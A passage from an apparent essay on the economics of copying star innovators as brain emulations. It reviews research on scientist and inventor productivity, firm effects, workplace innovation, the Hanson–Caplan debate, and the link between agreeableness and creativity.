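A stable *Q* could come from a scientist's circumstances rather than their brain. Sinatra and colleagues say that the cause of the differences in *Q* is unknown, and that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected other lasting features of a scientist's situation. Leaving out individual collaborators made little difference, but they did not settle what education, institution or field contributes. Someone who spends 30 years at a famous university may have a high and very steady *Q* partly because people read work from famous universities, and a copy working in a data centre would lose that advantage.

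Citations may exaggerate the person's role. Studies of how misprints spread between reference lists suggest that scientists copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) acknowledges that the original model of random copying conflicts with the physicists' data, but argues that an upgraded version could explain them too. If so, *Q* may partly reflect the way citations multiply, which doesn't matter to an employer who wants a better battery.

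The sample is also limited to people who lasted 20 years in physics and kept publishing, so it omits anyone who started well and then left. Sinatra and colleagues report the same pattern in six other disciplines, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that both the random timing of the best work and the *Q* model fit creative careers outside science. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of physics, but reputation could also contribute to the repeated success of novelists and film directors.

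*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts the *Q* model as a description of how people differ, but argues that it can't describe how impact changes within one career. People have hot streaks, periods when their work does unusually well. The single best work can still come at any point in a career, with other very good ones near it. The timing of a scan could therefore matter to an employer. If a hot streak comes from a person's line of thought, a scan taken during the streak might preserve it, and every copy could continue from there. If it comes from an opportunity in the field, the copies would all be pursuing the same one.

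### Inventors with long records

Industrial inventors don't entirely fit the physicists' pattern. Conti, Gambardella and Mariani (2014), in *Learning to Be Edison*, followed 5,144 European inventors and compared each with their own earlier record, so fixed differences between people could not affect the result. As inventors accumulated inventions, they produced new ones faster, but each new one was less likely to be a breakthrough. The faster rate outweighed the lower odds, so established inventors made breakthroughs more often than beginners.

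Suppose a beginner makes one invention a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of being a breakthrough. She can expect one breakthrough in 50 years. If experience triples her rate of invention but halves each invention's odds of being a breakthrough, she can expect one in about 33 years. In *Invention*, a short article for Bocconi University, the same three researchers explained the difference by saying that young researchers tend to have the most disruptive ideas while senior ones have more ideas.

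An employer could choose between a younger and an older emulation of the same person if she had been scanned at both ages. The older version is better when most of the cost of an attempt is running the emulation while it thinks. When each attempt needs a pilot plant or a clinical trial, the price of the hardware hardly matters, and the younger version is better because its odds of success are higher.

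It is less clear why the odds fall. *Precocious Inventors* (Michlbauer and Zwick, 2021) describes a study of hard disk drive patents in which Audia and Goncalo found that successful inventors tended to keep exploiting their earlier ideas rather than explore new ones. Copies would inherit this tendency because it is a habit of mind.

*Learning to Be Edison* also reports that established inventors had less of an advantage where the firm controlled the research targets. If the firm's control reduced the advantage, an employer that copies a great inventor and then tells the copies what to work on would lose some of the ability it chose the inventor for. But the relationship might not be causal, since firms may set targets mainly in fields where experience helps less anyway.

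### Whether early success feeds on itself

Michlbauer and Zwick tested for cumulative advantage among 1,240 German inventors. They linked the inventors' European patents from 1978 to 2010 to a survey about each person's education, personality and jobs.

An inventor counted as an early success if the first patent came unusually soon after the end of education, within about four years, or if other patents cited it unusually often. The fast starters went on to produce about 50 per cent more patents per working year than the rest. Those with a highly cited first patent produced about 20 per cent more. Either ability or cumulative advantage, where success makes further success more likely, could explain these figures. But under cumulative advantage, people who were very productive in their first years should later pull further ahead, and they fell back towards the average. The early successes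 also fell back, though by less.

This test is weaker than it looks because it compares early output with the change from early to later output. Someone who had a lucky start has both high early output and a large drop afterwards. Luck alone would therefore make early leaders appear to fall back, and it could hide a modest cumulative advantage. A second test avoids this problem by looking for the extra resources that early success is supposed to bring. Michlbauer and Zwick found that inventors who succeeded early did not later get more research time, more co-inventors or larger employers than other inventors. That is fairly good evidence that most of their lead came from the inventors themselves, at least in German industry, where private firms owned 95 per cent of the first patents. The result might well be different for a university scientist who depends on grants and doctoral students.

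Some of the advantage that success brings is psychological. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024), a study of 320,000 late-career scientists, draws on older research in which top performers work hard to avoid disappointing their colleagues or themselves, while people at the bottom lose confidence in their abilities. A copy would remember the original's successes and start with the same confidence. Nobody knows how long that confidence would last once the copy learned it was one of a thousand.

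### How much belongs to the employer

Economists separate an inventor's contribution from the firm's by following inventors who change jobs. Output that stays the same after a move is probably due to the inventor, while output that shifts to the new firm's usual level is probably due to the firm. Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues used this method on 37 years of US patents in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (2020). According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, their data covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, and what the inventors brought with them was five to ten times as important as the firm's capabilities.

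Liu, Mao and Tian (2023), in *The role of human capital*, got a similar ratio from 204,678 inventors, 16 per cent of whom had changed firms. They also give the absolute shares, which are more useful here. Lasting differences between inventors account for about 28 per cent of the variance in log patents per year, and differences between firms for 4.5 per cent. For citations per patent the figures are 27 and 3 per cent. (Their text gives the inventors 53 and 62 per cent, but those are shares of the part that the model explains.)

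The 28 per cent could be too high or too low. It could be too high because there are only about six yearly observations per inventor, so the inventor's share includes some luck. It could be too low because Liu and colleagues control separately for each inventor's patents in the previous three years, and that control must absorb some ability. The figure also covers only one year's output. Over a long record, luck averages out, but the firm's effect does not if the inventor stayed there. If the firm were the only lasting circumstance, these shares would mean that the inventor was responsible for about 86 per cent of the variation in very long records. But the inventor's share also includes the effects of speciality and reputation, which move with the inventor from job to job. A copy would keep the speciality and might lose the reputation.

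The firm matters far more for the kind of work people do. Liu and colleagues call a patent exploratory if at least 60 per cent of its citations are to knowledge that is new to the firm. Inventors account for 32 per cent of the variance in how exploratory patents are, and firms for 24 per cent. Firms mattered more after some US state courts adopted a doctrine that stops employees who know trade secrets from joining other firms. Inventors counted for about 1.3 times as much as firms before the change and about 0.6 times as much afterwards. Emulations that can't leave at all might resemble the inventors who worked under the doctrine, so copies of a daring inventor might produce cautious work for a cautious employer.

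Even so, most changes of employer seem to affect output only modestly. *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?* uses the job histories of more than 760,000 US inventors. It reports that inventors who joined an established firm produced 6 to 11 per cent less than those who joined a young one, while earning 12.6 per cent more. That loss is small compared with the differences in the table above.

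Financial analysts' performance seems to depend more on the firm. Groysberg and Nanda (2004) studied analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. The published version, *Can They Take It With Them?*, reports that stars who changed employer did worse immediately and for at least five years afterward. The decline was largest for those who moved to a weaker firm or moved alone. Stars who moved between equally capable firms recovered after two years, and those who moved to a better firm or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline. Banks tend to hire stars after a very good spell, so some decline would have come anyway, but that doesn't explain why those who brought colleagues showed no significant decline.

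An employer of emulations has remedies that the banks lacked. If the decline comes from having to learn how a new firm works, one copy can learn this and the employer can then copy it. If the star needs particular colleagues, the employer can copy the whole team, but this takes more hardware. A star who produces 12 times the average, but only with four colleagues who do nothing except support the star, yields 2.4 times the average per unit of hardware.

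### How many stay at the top

If records mostly reflected lasting ability, most people at the top in one period would still be there in the next. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* reviews older literature that tends to find this pattern. It quotes the economist David, who wrote in 1994 that scientists who enter the productivity elite rarely leave it in the following period.

Later data show much more movement. Kwiek and Roszka (2022), in *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?*, traced full professors back through their earlier ranks. Of those who were in the top productivity class as assistant professors, 52.6 per cent were still in it as associate professors, and 50.8 per cent of the top associate professors were still in it as full professors. Hardly anyone went from the top class to the bottom. Being a top associate professor raised the odds of being a top full professor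 by 361 per cent, while being a top assistant professor raised them by 179 per cent, so the more recent record was the better predictor.

If, for illustration, the top class is the best fifth, luck alone would keep 20 per cent of its members there. If the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, keeping about 52 per cent requires a correlation of roughly 0.64 between output in one period and the next. At that correlation, a copy of someone three standard deviations above the mean would produce about 5.6 times the average. That estimate is probably too high, because the correlation includes the effect of everything that lasted from one rank to the next, such as the university and the research group. The sample also leaves out anyone whose output fell so far that they never became a full professor.

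### Measuring it with trial copies

An employer of emulations could measure ρ directly, without relying on any of this. It could start two copies of each of a hundred templates, give them all the same working conditions, and keep the two copies of each template apart. The correlation between the paired copies' log outputs would estimate ρ, with a standard error of about 0.08 if the true value were near 0.5. Employers today can't run this experiment because they can't hire two copies of the same person.

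The method works well for frequent output, such as routine patents or solved bugs. Breakthroughs are much harder to test for, because most copies would finish the trial without one. Suppose an ordinary researcher makes one breakthrough in a hundred years of work and a candidate template makes two. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the employer needs about 68 breakthroughs in total, which takes roughly 2,300 years of work by copies of the researcher and as many by copies of the template. A thousand copies of each could finish in a little over two years of their own time. Faster hardware would fit those years into less calendar time, but it wouldn't speed up chemical reactions or clinical trials. Somebody also has to decide which results were breakthroughs, and Sinatra and colleagues waited for ten years of citations to do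 so.

Testing a hundred candidates in this way would take over 200,000 years of work, and the winner's score would be partly luck, so its next copies would again score lower. The employer could save money by judging the trial on small, frequent results, but it would then tend to choose people who reliably produce small results, who may not be the ones who produce the rare large ones.

Rerunning a discovery would take fewer resources. If the employer had a saved state from shortly before a breakthrough, it could start a few hundred copies from that state, without telling them about the breakthrough, and count how many made the same discovery. If nearly all of them did, the breakthrough owed little to luck after that point, though the person may have been lucky to get that far. Such a test would be weaker evidence of how the template would handle a new problem. Even if a template does well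 in trials, its copies may repeat each other's ideas.

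## How much innovation comes from everyone else

Hanson doubts that a firm could do without its ordinary workers' ideas. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, he reasons that most research behind innovation is applied, so most innovation by emulations should consist of many small improvements from practical work. If so, an employer who gives a few stars independence and drills everyone else into compliance damages the main source of innovation.

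Caplan asked why the pattern wouldn't reverse when the innovators are all copies of a few people and therefore very similar. Hanson's reply left the question open. He said that he had cited sources showing that most past innovation came from small innovations, that emulations should be no different, and that he had no idea what Caplan was thinking.

Caplan presumably meant that similar minds notice similar things. Suppose anyone doing a job has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw in the procedure. If ten unrelated people do the job, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If ten copies of one person do it and all notice the same things, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Real copies would do somewhat better, because their experiences would differ after copying.

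But the copies would also work in different places. Copies of one clerk at a hospital, a port and a bank would meet three sets of procedures and find about 30 per cent of the flaws in each. Small improvements depend a lot on who happens to encounter the problem, and copying people doesn't reduce the number of places where they work. Breakthroughs more often need someone to see a well-known problem differently, so a shortage of different minds should reduce them more. If so, relying on a few copied minds would make small improvements more important relative to breakthroughs, the opposite of what Caplan suggested.

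Hanson gave another reason for his view in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*. He argued that the overall rate of innovation usually looks steady because it is made of many small, fairly independent pieces, and even the rare big ones barely change the total. He made an exception for four changes in the process of innovation itself: natural selection, culture, farming and industry. The inference from a steady rate to many small innovations is weak, because big inventions spread slowly and so could also produce a steady rate. If a new kind of motor eventually cuts costs by 10 per cent but firms take 40 years to adopt it, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth, which is too little to show up as a jump.

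### What the growth figures cover

*How Destructive Is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) estimated how much US productivity growth came from firms improving their own products. The other sources of growth it considered were "creative destruction", in which a firm takes over a rival's product by making a better version, and entirely new kinds of product. It used census records of employment at all private firms outside farming from 1983 to 2013.

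The records don't show who improved what, so the three economists inferred it from how firms grew and shrank. A firm that improves its own product usually gains some customers and hires a few more people. A firm that takes over a rival's product can double in size, and the rival may close. If most growth came from firms taking over rivals' products, there should be many large jumps in employment and few small changes. The economists built a model with all three kinds of innovation and looked for the mixture that best reproduced the actual pattern of hiring, job losses, new firms and closures.

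| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Firms taking over rivals' products | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| New kinds of product | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

This may support Hanson less than it first appears to, because the first row measures improvements by the firm that already owns the product, and those may be neither small nor the work of ordinary employees. A new processor from a company that already sells processors counts as an improvement to its own product, even if six star engineers designed it. The model also can't be used to show that firms' improvements to their own products are smaller than the improvements that displace rivals, because it assumes that both have the same average size, which was about 7.5 per cent for 1983 to 1993.

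The estimates are also sensitive to the data. In the last decade, firms that grew less than threefold created 36 per cent of the new jobs, but only 21 per cent in the best-fitting model. This gap suggests the model makes takeovers too common. But when Garcia-Macia and colleagues used changes in manufacturers' productivity to estimate how employment would have changed, the share of job creation from these smaller expansions fell from 50 to 32 per cent, which allows for more takeovers.

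Klenow and Li, in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, used the same census records for individual plants. They found that firms no more than five years old accounted for almost half of growth, although most growth came from existing firms improving their own products. They assumed that each plant makes one product, and that takeovers and new kinds of product arrive only through new plants. An old factory that switched to a radically better product would therefore count as improving what it already made. An employer can learn from these estimates that established products keep improving, but not whose ideas improved them.

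### Learning on the job

Economists call productivity gains that come from practice "learning by doing". In his 1962 paper, Kenneth Arrow gave the example of the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which had no new investment for 15 years but raised its output per hour by close to 2 per cent a year, or about 35 per cent over the whole period.

The total savings at Horndal don't show who found them. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Samuel Hollander (1965) studied DuPont's rayon plants and attributed most of the fall in unit costs from new technology to minor technical changes. Many of these changes, though minor, came from the plants' technical staff rather than machine operators. An employer who trained the operators to comply but left the plant engineers free might therefore keep much of this improvement. The free minority would then have to include those engineers, which would make it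 much larger than a handful of star innovators.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) followed a car assembly plant through a year of production. Defects per car fell by roughly 70 per cent in the first eight weeks. When a second shift started work, its defect rate was close to what the first shift's had fallen to by then, although its workers had not had the same weeks of practice. The researchers concluded that workers were important for finding problems, but that most of the resulting knowledge ended up in the plant's equipment and procedures. For this kind of learning, an employer needs workers who report problems and someone with the authority to fix them, but the workers needn't be independent.

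But getting people to report ideas takes some effort. *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas* (Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth, 2017) describes a trial at a large technology company that already had an online suggestion system. The company randomly split 19 teams into two groups and rewarded approved ideas in only one. The rewards substantially raised the quality of the ideas and led more people to submit them. So without rewards, employees had either kept good ideas to themselves or not bothered to look for them, even though they were free to make suggestions. Very compliant workers might look for improvements simply because the boss asked, but nobody knows whether ideas produced on request would be as good.

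### The Ortega hypothesis

Scientists have had a similar argument about their own profession. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed in good part through the work of "fabulously mediocre" men, and of men who were less than mediocre. His remark gave rise to the *Ortega hypothesis*, that great discoveries rest on many modest contributions. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole rejected it in 1972, after studying whose work physicists cited. They argued that only a small minority of scientists contribute to progress through their publications, and that science would lose little if only excellent scientists received support. Their argument, applied to a firm, is almost exactly the case for a split workforce.

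Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test with far more data. They took the articles published in 2003 in 6,578 journals and looked up how often other papers had cited each work in those articles' reference lists. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited papers and ordinary ones should cite middling work equally often. If science advances from giant to giant, the most cited papers should cite earlier work that was also among the most cited more often than other papers do.

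The second prediction held in all four broad fields that Bornmann and colleagues studied. Papers in the top 1 per cent by citations drew more heavily on earlier top papers than less cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and especially small in the social sciences. Authors might have been citing famous papers merely because they were famous, but the results barely changed when Bornmann and colleagues counted only references to papers from 2002, whose later fame the citing authors could hardly have known about.

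This is decent evidence that influence in science is concentrated, but much weaker evidence that anyone is dispensable. In the life and health sciences, somewhat more than 20 per cent of references went to the top 1 per cent of papers, but most of the rest went to lower-ranked work. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable part of what top papers cite is middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it. A chemist may cite a famous theory five times and a table of boiling points once, yet be unable to finish the paper without the table.

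Citations also miss much of the help scientists receive. M. H. and B. R. MacRoberts criticised the Coles' conclusion on these grounds in *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis* (1987). In an earlier study of a small sample of papers, they had found that the reference lists covered only about 30 per cent of the influences they could detect in the text. Technicians and instrument makers hardly appear in reference lists, though the experimental science Ortega was describing depends on them.

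*Status drives how we cite* (2020), a survey of authors, gives the Coles some support. It reports that highly cited papers were more likely than others to have changed which problems researchers pursued and how. Earlier work had estimated that the most cited 10 per cent of papers receive up to half of all citations, and the survey suggests that their share of real influence is even larger. But researchers also tended to find these papers through social connections, come across them early in a project and read them more carefully. Some of the papers' influence may therefore come from being noticed first, and less famous papers might have done nearly as well in their place.

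### Stars and the people around them

We would learn more by removing a scientist and seeing what happened to everyone else. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, came close by studying eminent life scientists who died suddenly. They started with 10,349 elite researchers and selected those who died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active. They dropped 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming, which left 112. On average, these stars died at 57, with 139 papers and 47 coauthors on the faculty of US medical schools. For comparison, the study used similar scientists whose star coauthors were still alive.

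After the death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Across 47 coauthors, that equals the output of about two to four of them, on top of the loss of the star's own work. Coauthors did not lose more when the star had good connections to funding bodies, so the stars were probably not just helping their friends to get grants. Coauthors who worked on closely related topics lost more than those who worked on distant ones, and Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the field had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

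This helps the case for copying stars, because a star in a saved state can't die, and each new copy could in principle give ideas to dozens of people. But the coauthors were scientists with their own laboratories, who could drop a project when the star suggested a better one. A worker with fixed instructions can't make much use of a suggestion like that. The coauthors also kept 92 to 95 per cent of their output after the star died, so most of their work evidently did not depend on the star. There is no counterpart study of how much stars owe to ordinary colleagues, which would require removing 47 people from around one star.

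Patents give a rough idea of what inventors achieve without colleagues. *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming, 2010) used over half a million patents to compare inventors who worked alone with teams. It counted a patent as a breakthrough if it was later among the very most cited. Lone inventors were less likely to produce breakthroughs and more likely to produce very poor patents, and those who belonged to no organisation did worst. Teams did better partly because they had more varied experience and wider networks of outside contacts. Copies of a single star inventor working together would have neither advantage, at least at first.

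However, teams use more people. Suppose that a lone inventor's patent has a 4 per cent chance of being a breakthrough, and a patent by a team of three has a 6 per cent chance. If each patent takes a year, three inventors can expect 0.12 breakthroughs a year working apart and only 0.06 working together. The team does better per patent but worse per worker, and the result per worker matters more to an emulation employer, who pays for every worker.

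Small teams also seem to do a different kind of work. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises a study by Wu, Wang and Evans of 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. Teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas, and tended to build on older and less popular work. Large teams more often developed ideas that were already recent and prominent, many of which had come from small teams. Wu and his coauthors measured this with a disruption score:

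$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of the works in its reference list, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of those works, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper. A score near 1 means that later authors treat the paper as a fresh start, while a score near −1 means they treat it as an addition to what came before.

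Every extra reference in a paper lowers its *D* score, even if the paper is just as original, because later authors have another chance to cite something on the list. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argued this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. In their reanalysis, disruption fell only very slightly as team size increased, and for teams of eight or more it rose. It would therefore be rash to organise a firm around the difference between small and large teams. Even if the original finding holds, it only partly supports a split workforce. The small teams look like the free minority, but the members of large teams are developing new ideas, not merely following instructions.

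### What strict compliance could cost

Since nobody has measured how much productivity growth comes from ordinary workers' ideas, an estimate of the damage has to start from an assumption. Suppose that ordinary workers supply 60 per cent of growth and the free minority supplies 40 per cent. (The first figure happens to be close to the 59.1 per cent in the table above, but that one includes everything that research departments do.) If strict compliance halves the ordinary workers' part, growth becomes

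$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7$$

of what it was. It falls by 30 per cent even though the minority is as productive as before. To make up the loss, the minority must supply 0.7 instead of 0.4, which means producing 75 per cent more.

More generally, if ordinary workers supply a share *a* of growth and a fraction *r* of their contribution survives, the minority's output has to rise by *a*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *a*) to keep growth unchanged. The table uses *r* = 0.5.

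| Ordinary workers' share of growth | Fall in growth | Extra output needed from the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 60% | 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 200% |

Copying makes it easier than it sounds to get 75 per cent more ideas from the free minority. If that minority is one worker in a thousand and its output of ideas is proportional to its numbers, the firm needs 1.75 free workers in a thousand. If the copies repeat each other so much that output rises only with the fifth root of their number, the firm needs 1.75⁵, or about 16, times as many free workers, which is still only 1.6 per cent of the workforce. If a free innovator's ideas can replace the missing ones, the employer should start more free innovators.

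A few innovators may not be able to make up for what ordinary workers stop contributing. Adding a second innovator to a research office doesn't help if neither knows that a valve sticks on cold mornings. The two sources of growth may also depend on each other. Hollander noted that minor improvements tend to run out unless a major change gives people something new to improve, and a major change is often worth little until people have worked out its faults. If the contributions multiply, with the same weights as exponents (0.4 for the minority and 0.6 for ordinary workers), halving the ordinary workers' part cuts growth by 34 per cent, and the minority has to produce 183 per cent more to make up for it.

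A firm might choose strict compliance anyway, because it saves money immediately while the loss from slower innovation builds up gradually. Suppose productivity would grow by 2 per cent a year with independent workers, who cost a fifth more, and by 1.4 per cent with strictly compliant ones. The firm with compliant workers would have lower costs for the first 31 years. If it can copy its rivals' improvements, it may never fall behind, though there would be fewer improvements to copy if every firm chose strict compliance.

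### Where close instruction leaves room

A compliant temperament need not halve a worker's contribution to innovation. A worker who never argues can still report what they notice, and may do so more readily than a resentful one. Most of the damage would come from working conditions: a ban on departing from the set method, no time to think, or no one to tell. When staff protest with a "work-to-rule", following every regulation to the letter, service slows down because managers normally rely on them to use some judgement.

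Workers who follow detailed instructions can still improve how the work is done if they have a say in revising the instructions. *Time-and-Motion Regained* (Adler, 1993) describes NUMMI, a car plant in California that General Motors and Toyota ran jointly. The instructions specified the movements of each job in detail, but the workers timed the jobs and wrote the instructions themselves. When someone found a better method, it became the standard for everyone.

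The opposite happened at a mobile phone factory in China that Ethan Bernstein studied in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). Students he placed on the assembly lines discovered that workers knew faster methods than the official ones but hid them when managers were watching. Bernstein then had curtains put up around some of the lines, and their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Docile copies presumably wouldn't hide a forbidden method from a manager, but they probably wouldn't have invented it either.

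Telling workers exactly how to do their jobs should do the least harm where results are quick to measure and a failed experiment does little damage, such as in checking invoices, testing software or assembling a standard product. Copying also gives employers a new way to improve these jobs. An employer could start ten copies of a clerk from the same saved state, give each the same thousand invoices and a different method, and compare their speed and mistakes. With human clerks, differences between the people would make the methods harder to compare. The copies would only have to follow instructions, but someone would still have to think of the ten methods.

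Repair work, nursing and selling are harder cases, because nobody can write instructions for every situation in advance. In *Talking about Machines*, the anthropologist Julian Orr (1996) described technicians who repaired photocopiers for Xerox. Their manuals often didn't cover the faults they met, so the technicians worked out their own diagnoses and shared them with each other as stories. A technician who only followed the manual would have fixed fewer machines and had no new diagnoses to share. In this kind of work, compliance may reduce ordinary workers' contribution to innovation by more than half.

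An employer could recover some of the lost innovation by sending free innovators to do ordinary jobs for, say, a week. If a thousand copies do the same job in the same way, one innovator can look for improvements for all of them, so the visits would cost very little. But a week may be too short to encounter rare faults, and a talented chemist may not be willing to spend it checking invoices.

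## Whether the best innovators are disagreeable

An employer needs a free minority only if its best innovators are harder to manage than other workers or work badly without freedom. Psychologists have measured the link between personality and creative achievement many times, and most of their findings are weaker and less consistent than the popular image of the difficult genius suggests.

"Disagreeable innovator" can mean someone who is low on agreeableness, someone with independent judgement, or someone who needs autonomy. People low on agreeableness quarrel, distrust others and don't defer. People with independent judgement reach conclusions from the evidence, whatever the boss or the majority believes. People who need autonomy do good work only when they can choose their problems or methods.

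Suppose a manager tells three chemists to make a compound by a route that won't work. The disagreeable chemist picks a fight, perhaps about the route and perhaps about something unrelated. The chemist with independent judgement reports that the route will fail, but tries it if the manager insists. The chemist who needs autonomy does poor work on any route she didn't choose. Independent judgement is very little burden to the employer, since someone only has to read the report. Autonomy means the worker spends some of her time on things the employer wouldn't have chosen. Disagreeableness takes up management time and can harm colleagues, so an employer might well welcome independent judgement, ration autonomy and refuse to tolerate quarrels.

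Hanson found that docility goes with neuroticism and low openness to experience as well as with agreeableness. Openness is the trait that best predicts creativity, so choosing docile people could reduce creativity even if agreeableness made no difference. For example, if docility correlates at −0.3 with openness, openness correlates at 0.5 with creativity, and nothing else connects docility to creativity, then docility correlates at −0.15 with creativity.

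Employers have reasons besides obedience to want agreeable workers. Wilmot and Ones (2022), in *Agreeableness and Its Consequences*, combined 142 meta-analyses covering 275 variables and more than 1.9 million people. Agreeableness was associated with the more desirable outcome for 93 per cent of the variables, though the average correlation was a modest 0.16. An employer who didn't care about docility would probably still choose fairly agreeable people for most jobs.

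### How strong the link is

*A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (Feist, 1998) is the usual evidence that the most creative people are disagreeable. Feist found that hostility, a marker of low agreeableness, went with greater creative achievement among both scientists and artists. It was among the larger effects, along with openness, impulsivity and low conscientiousness. The studies he combined mostly measured recognised achievement, such as eminence or experts' ratings, so they can't show whether hostile scientists have better ideas or are better at winning recognition for them.

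Some of Feist's figures comparing more and less creative scientists, listed in Matuschak's *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, suggest independence more than hostility. The more creative group scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on "achievement via independence", a scale for people who do well when they have to think for themselves, and 0.53 higher on dominance. They also scored 0.77 higher on tolerance, which measures acceptance of other people's beliefs and values, so a high score doesn't suggest a quarrelsome person. A difference of 0.5 still leaves a lot of overlap. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, 31 per cent of the more creative scientists score below the average of the less creative ones.

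Later research is mixed. *Cantankerous creativity* (Silvia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2011) describes a review by Batey and Furnham that linked low agreeableness to artistic and scientific creativity, but high agreeableness to everyday creativity, such as hobbies. It also cites Feist's later work with Barron, in which likeable and less deceitful people achieved more. A meta-analysis by Karwowski and Lebuda (2016) found a correlation of only 0.07, which could easily be zero, between agreeableness and people's belief in their own creativity. That belief is weak evidence that someone will produce a patent, and weaker evidence that they will make a breakthrough.

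Silvia and colleagues suspected that the standard five traits were part of the problem, because one of them, agreeableness, combines modesty with good temper. They gave 1,304 students a questionnaire that measures the two separately. One scale, honesty–humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. The other is still called agreeableness, but covers only forgiveness, gentleness, flexibility and patience. The students also reported their creative achievements and activities.

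Good temper made almost no difference (a standardised effect of −0.035), while honesty–humility had an effect of −0.20 and openness 0.55. On these figures, the creative students were somewhat more arrogant than the others but no more quarrelsome. An employer could tolerate this, since an arrogant worker may still follow instructions. The link with arrogance may not be real, because immodest people probably claim more achievements than modest people with the same record. Hardly any student has made a breakthrough, so the results may not apply to the best innovators.

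In *Individual Determinants of Inventor Productivity*, Frosch, Harhoff and colleagues studied the sort of people an employer would want to copy. They surveyed German inventors in clean technology, nanotechnology and mechanical engineering, and compared the answers of 1,312 of them with their European patents from 1978 to 2010. The correlation between agreeableness and an inventor's yearly patents or citations was between −0.02 and −0.03. The survey had only three questions per trait, and imprecise measurement makes a correlation look smaller than it is. But even if half the variation in the agreeableness scores were noise, a measured −0.03 would mean a true correlation of only about −0.04.

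The link was a little stronger near the top. Frosch and colleagues counted each inventor's patents that were cited more than average for their field and year, dividing the credit for each patent among its inventors. They defined "key inventors" as the tenth of the sample with the most such patents per working year. An extra point of agreeableness on the seven-point scale, about one standard deviation, was associated with a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of being a key inventor, from about 10 per cent to 8.5 for an otherwise typical inventor. The effect was not statistically significant in mechanical engineering or clean technology when each was analysed separately. Openness had a positive effect in the whole sample and in both fields. An employer searching the world would look for people much rarer than the top tenth of inventors, and the link could be stronger among them.

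Conscientiousness may be more of a problem for employers than agreeableness. More conscientious inventors had slightly fewer well-cited patents, in the whole sample and in each field. An employer who chose people for carefully following rules might therefore lose more inventiveness than one who chose them for being pleasant. But all these effects are small. Adding the five traits to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 15.1 to 16.7 per cent.

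### Having ideas and getting them used

Hunter and Cushenbery (2015), in *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, ran two experiments that separated having an idea from getting other people to use it. In the first, as Pacific Standard describes it, 201 students took a personality test and each wrote a marketing plan for an online university. They then did the same task in groups of three, so the researchers could see whose ideas the groups used. Disagreeable students' plans were generally no more original than anyone else's, but their groups used more of their ideas.

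In the second experiment, 291 people worked online with partners who were secretly assisting the researchers. The partners were either supportive or unsupportive, and offered either original or ordinary ideas. Disagreeable people shared more original ideas only when their partners were unsupportive and offered original ideas. When the partners were supportive and creative, disagreeable people made less creative proposals, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Disagreeable Personality Can Help Get Original Ideas Noticed*.

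The participants in both experiments were students doing a short task, not people trying to make a breakthrough, and the British Psychological Society notes that the benefit of disagreeableness might not last over weeks or years of working together. Still, the result may help explain why hostility appears in studies of eminent people but hardly at all among the German inventors. Eminence partly depends on getting sceptical colleagues to accept an idea, whereas a company's patent department may take up an inventor's idea with little resistance.

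If that is right, records of adopted work make disagreeable people look more creative than they are. Suppose two engineers each have ten equally good ideas a year. The stubborn one gets six adopted and the gentle one gets three, so the stubborn one looks twice as creative. An employer who ran emulations of both and read every idea they wrote down would get ten a year from each. Stubbornness would help the employer only if people had to be argued into using the ideas, and the employer can order compliant workers to try them.

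### How many people are both creative and docile

A difference between group averages is a poor guide to individuals. Suppose top innovators average 0.3 standard deviations below everyone else in agreeableness and vary as much as other people do. About 38 per cent of them would still be more agreeable than the average person. Today a company hiring a hundred innovators has to take many from the other 62 per cent, but an employer who can copy people may need to find only one agreeable innovator to copy.

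The employer would want someone much more docile than average, though, as well as exceptionally creative. In a population of 8 billion, 800,000 people are in the most creative 1 in 10,000. If creativity and docility are unrelated, 80,000 of them are also in the most docile tenth of humanity. If the two traits are negatively correlated, fewer are. At a correlation of −0.2, the 800,000 average about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean in docility, and only 1.7 per cent of them are in the most docile tenth.

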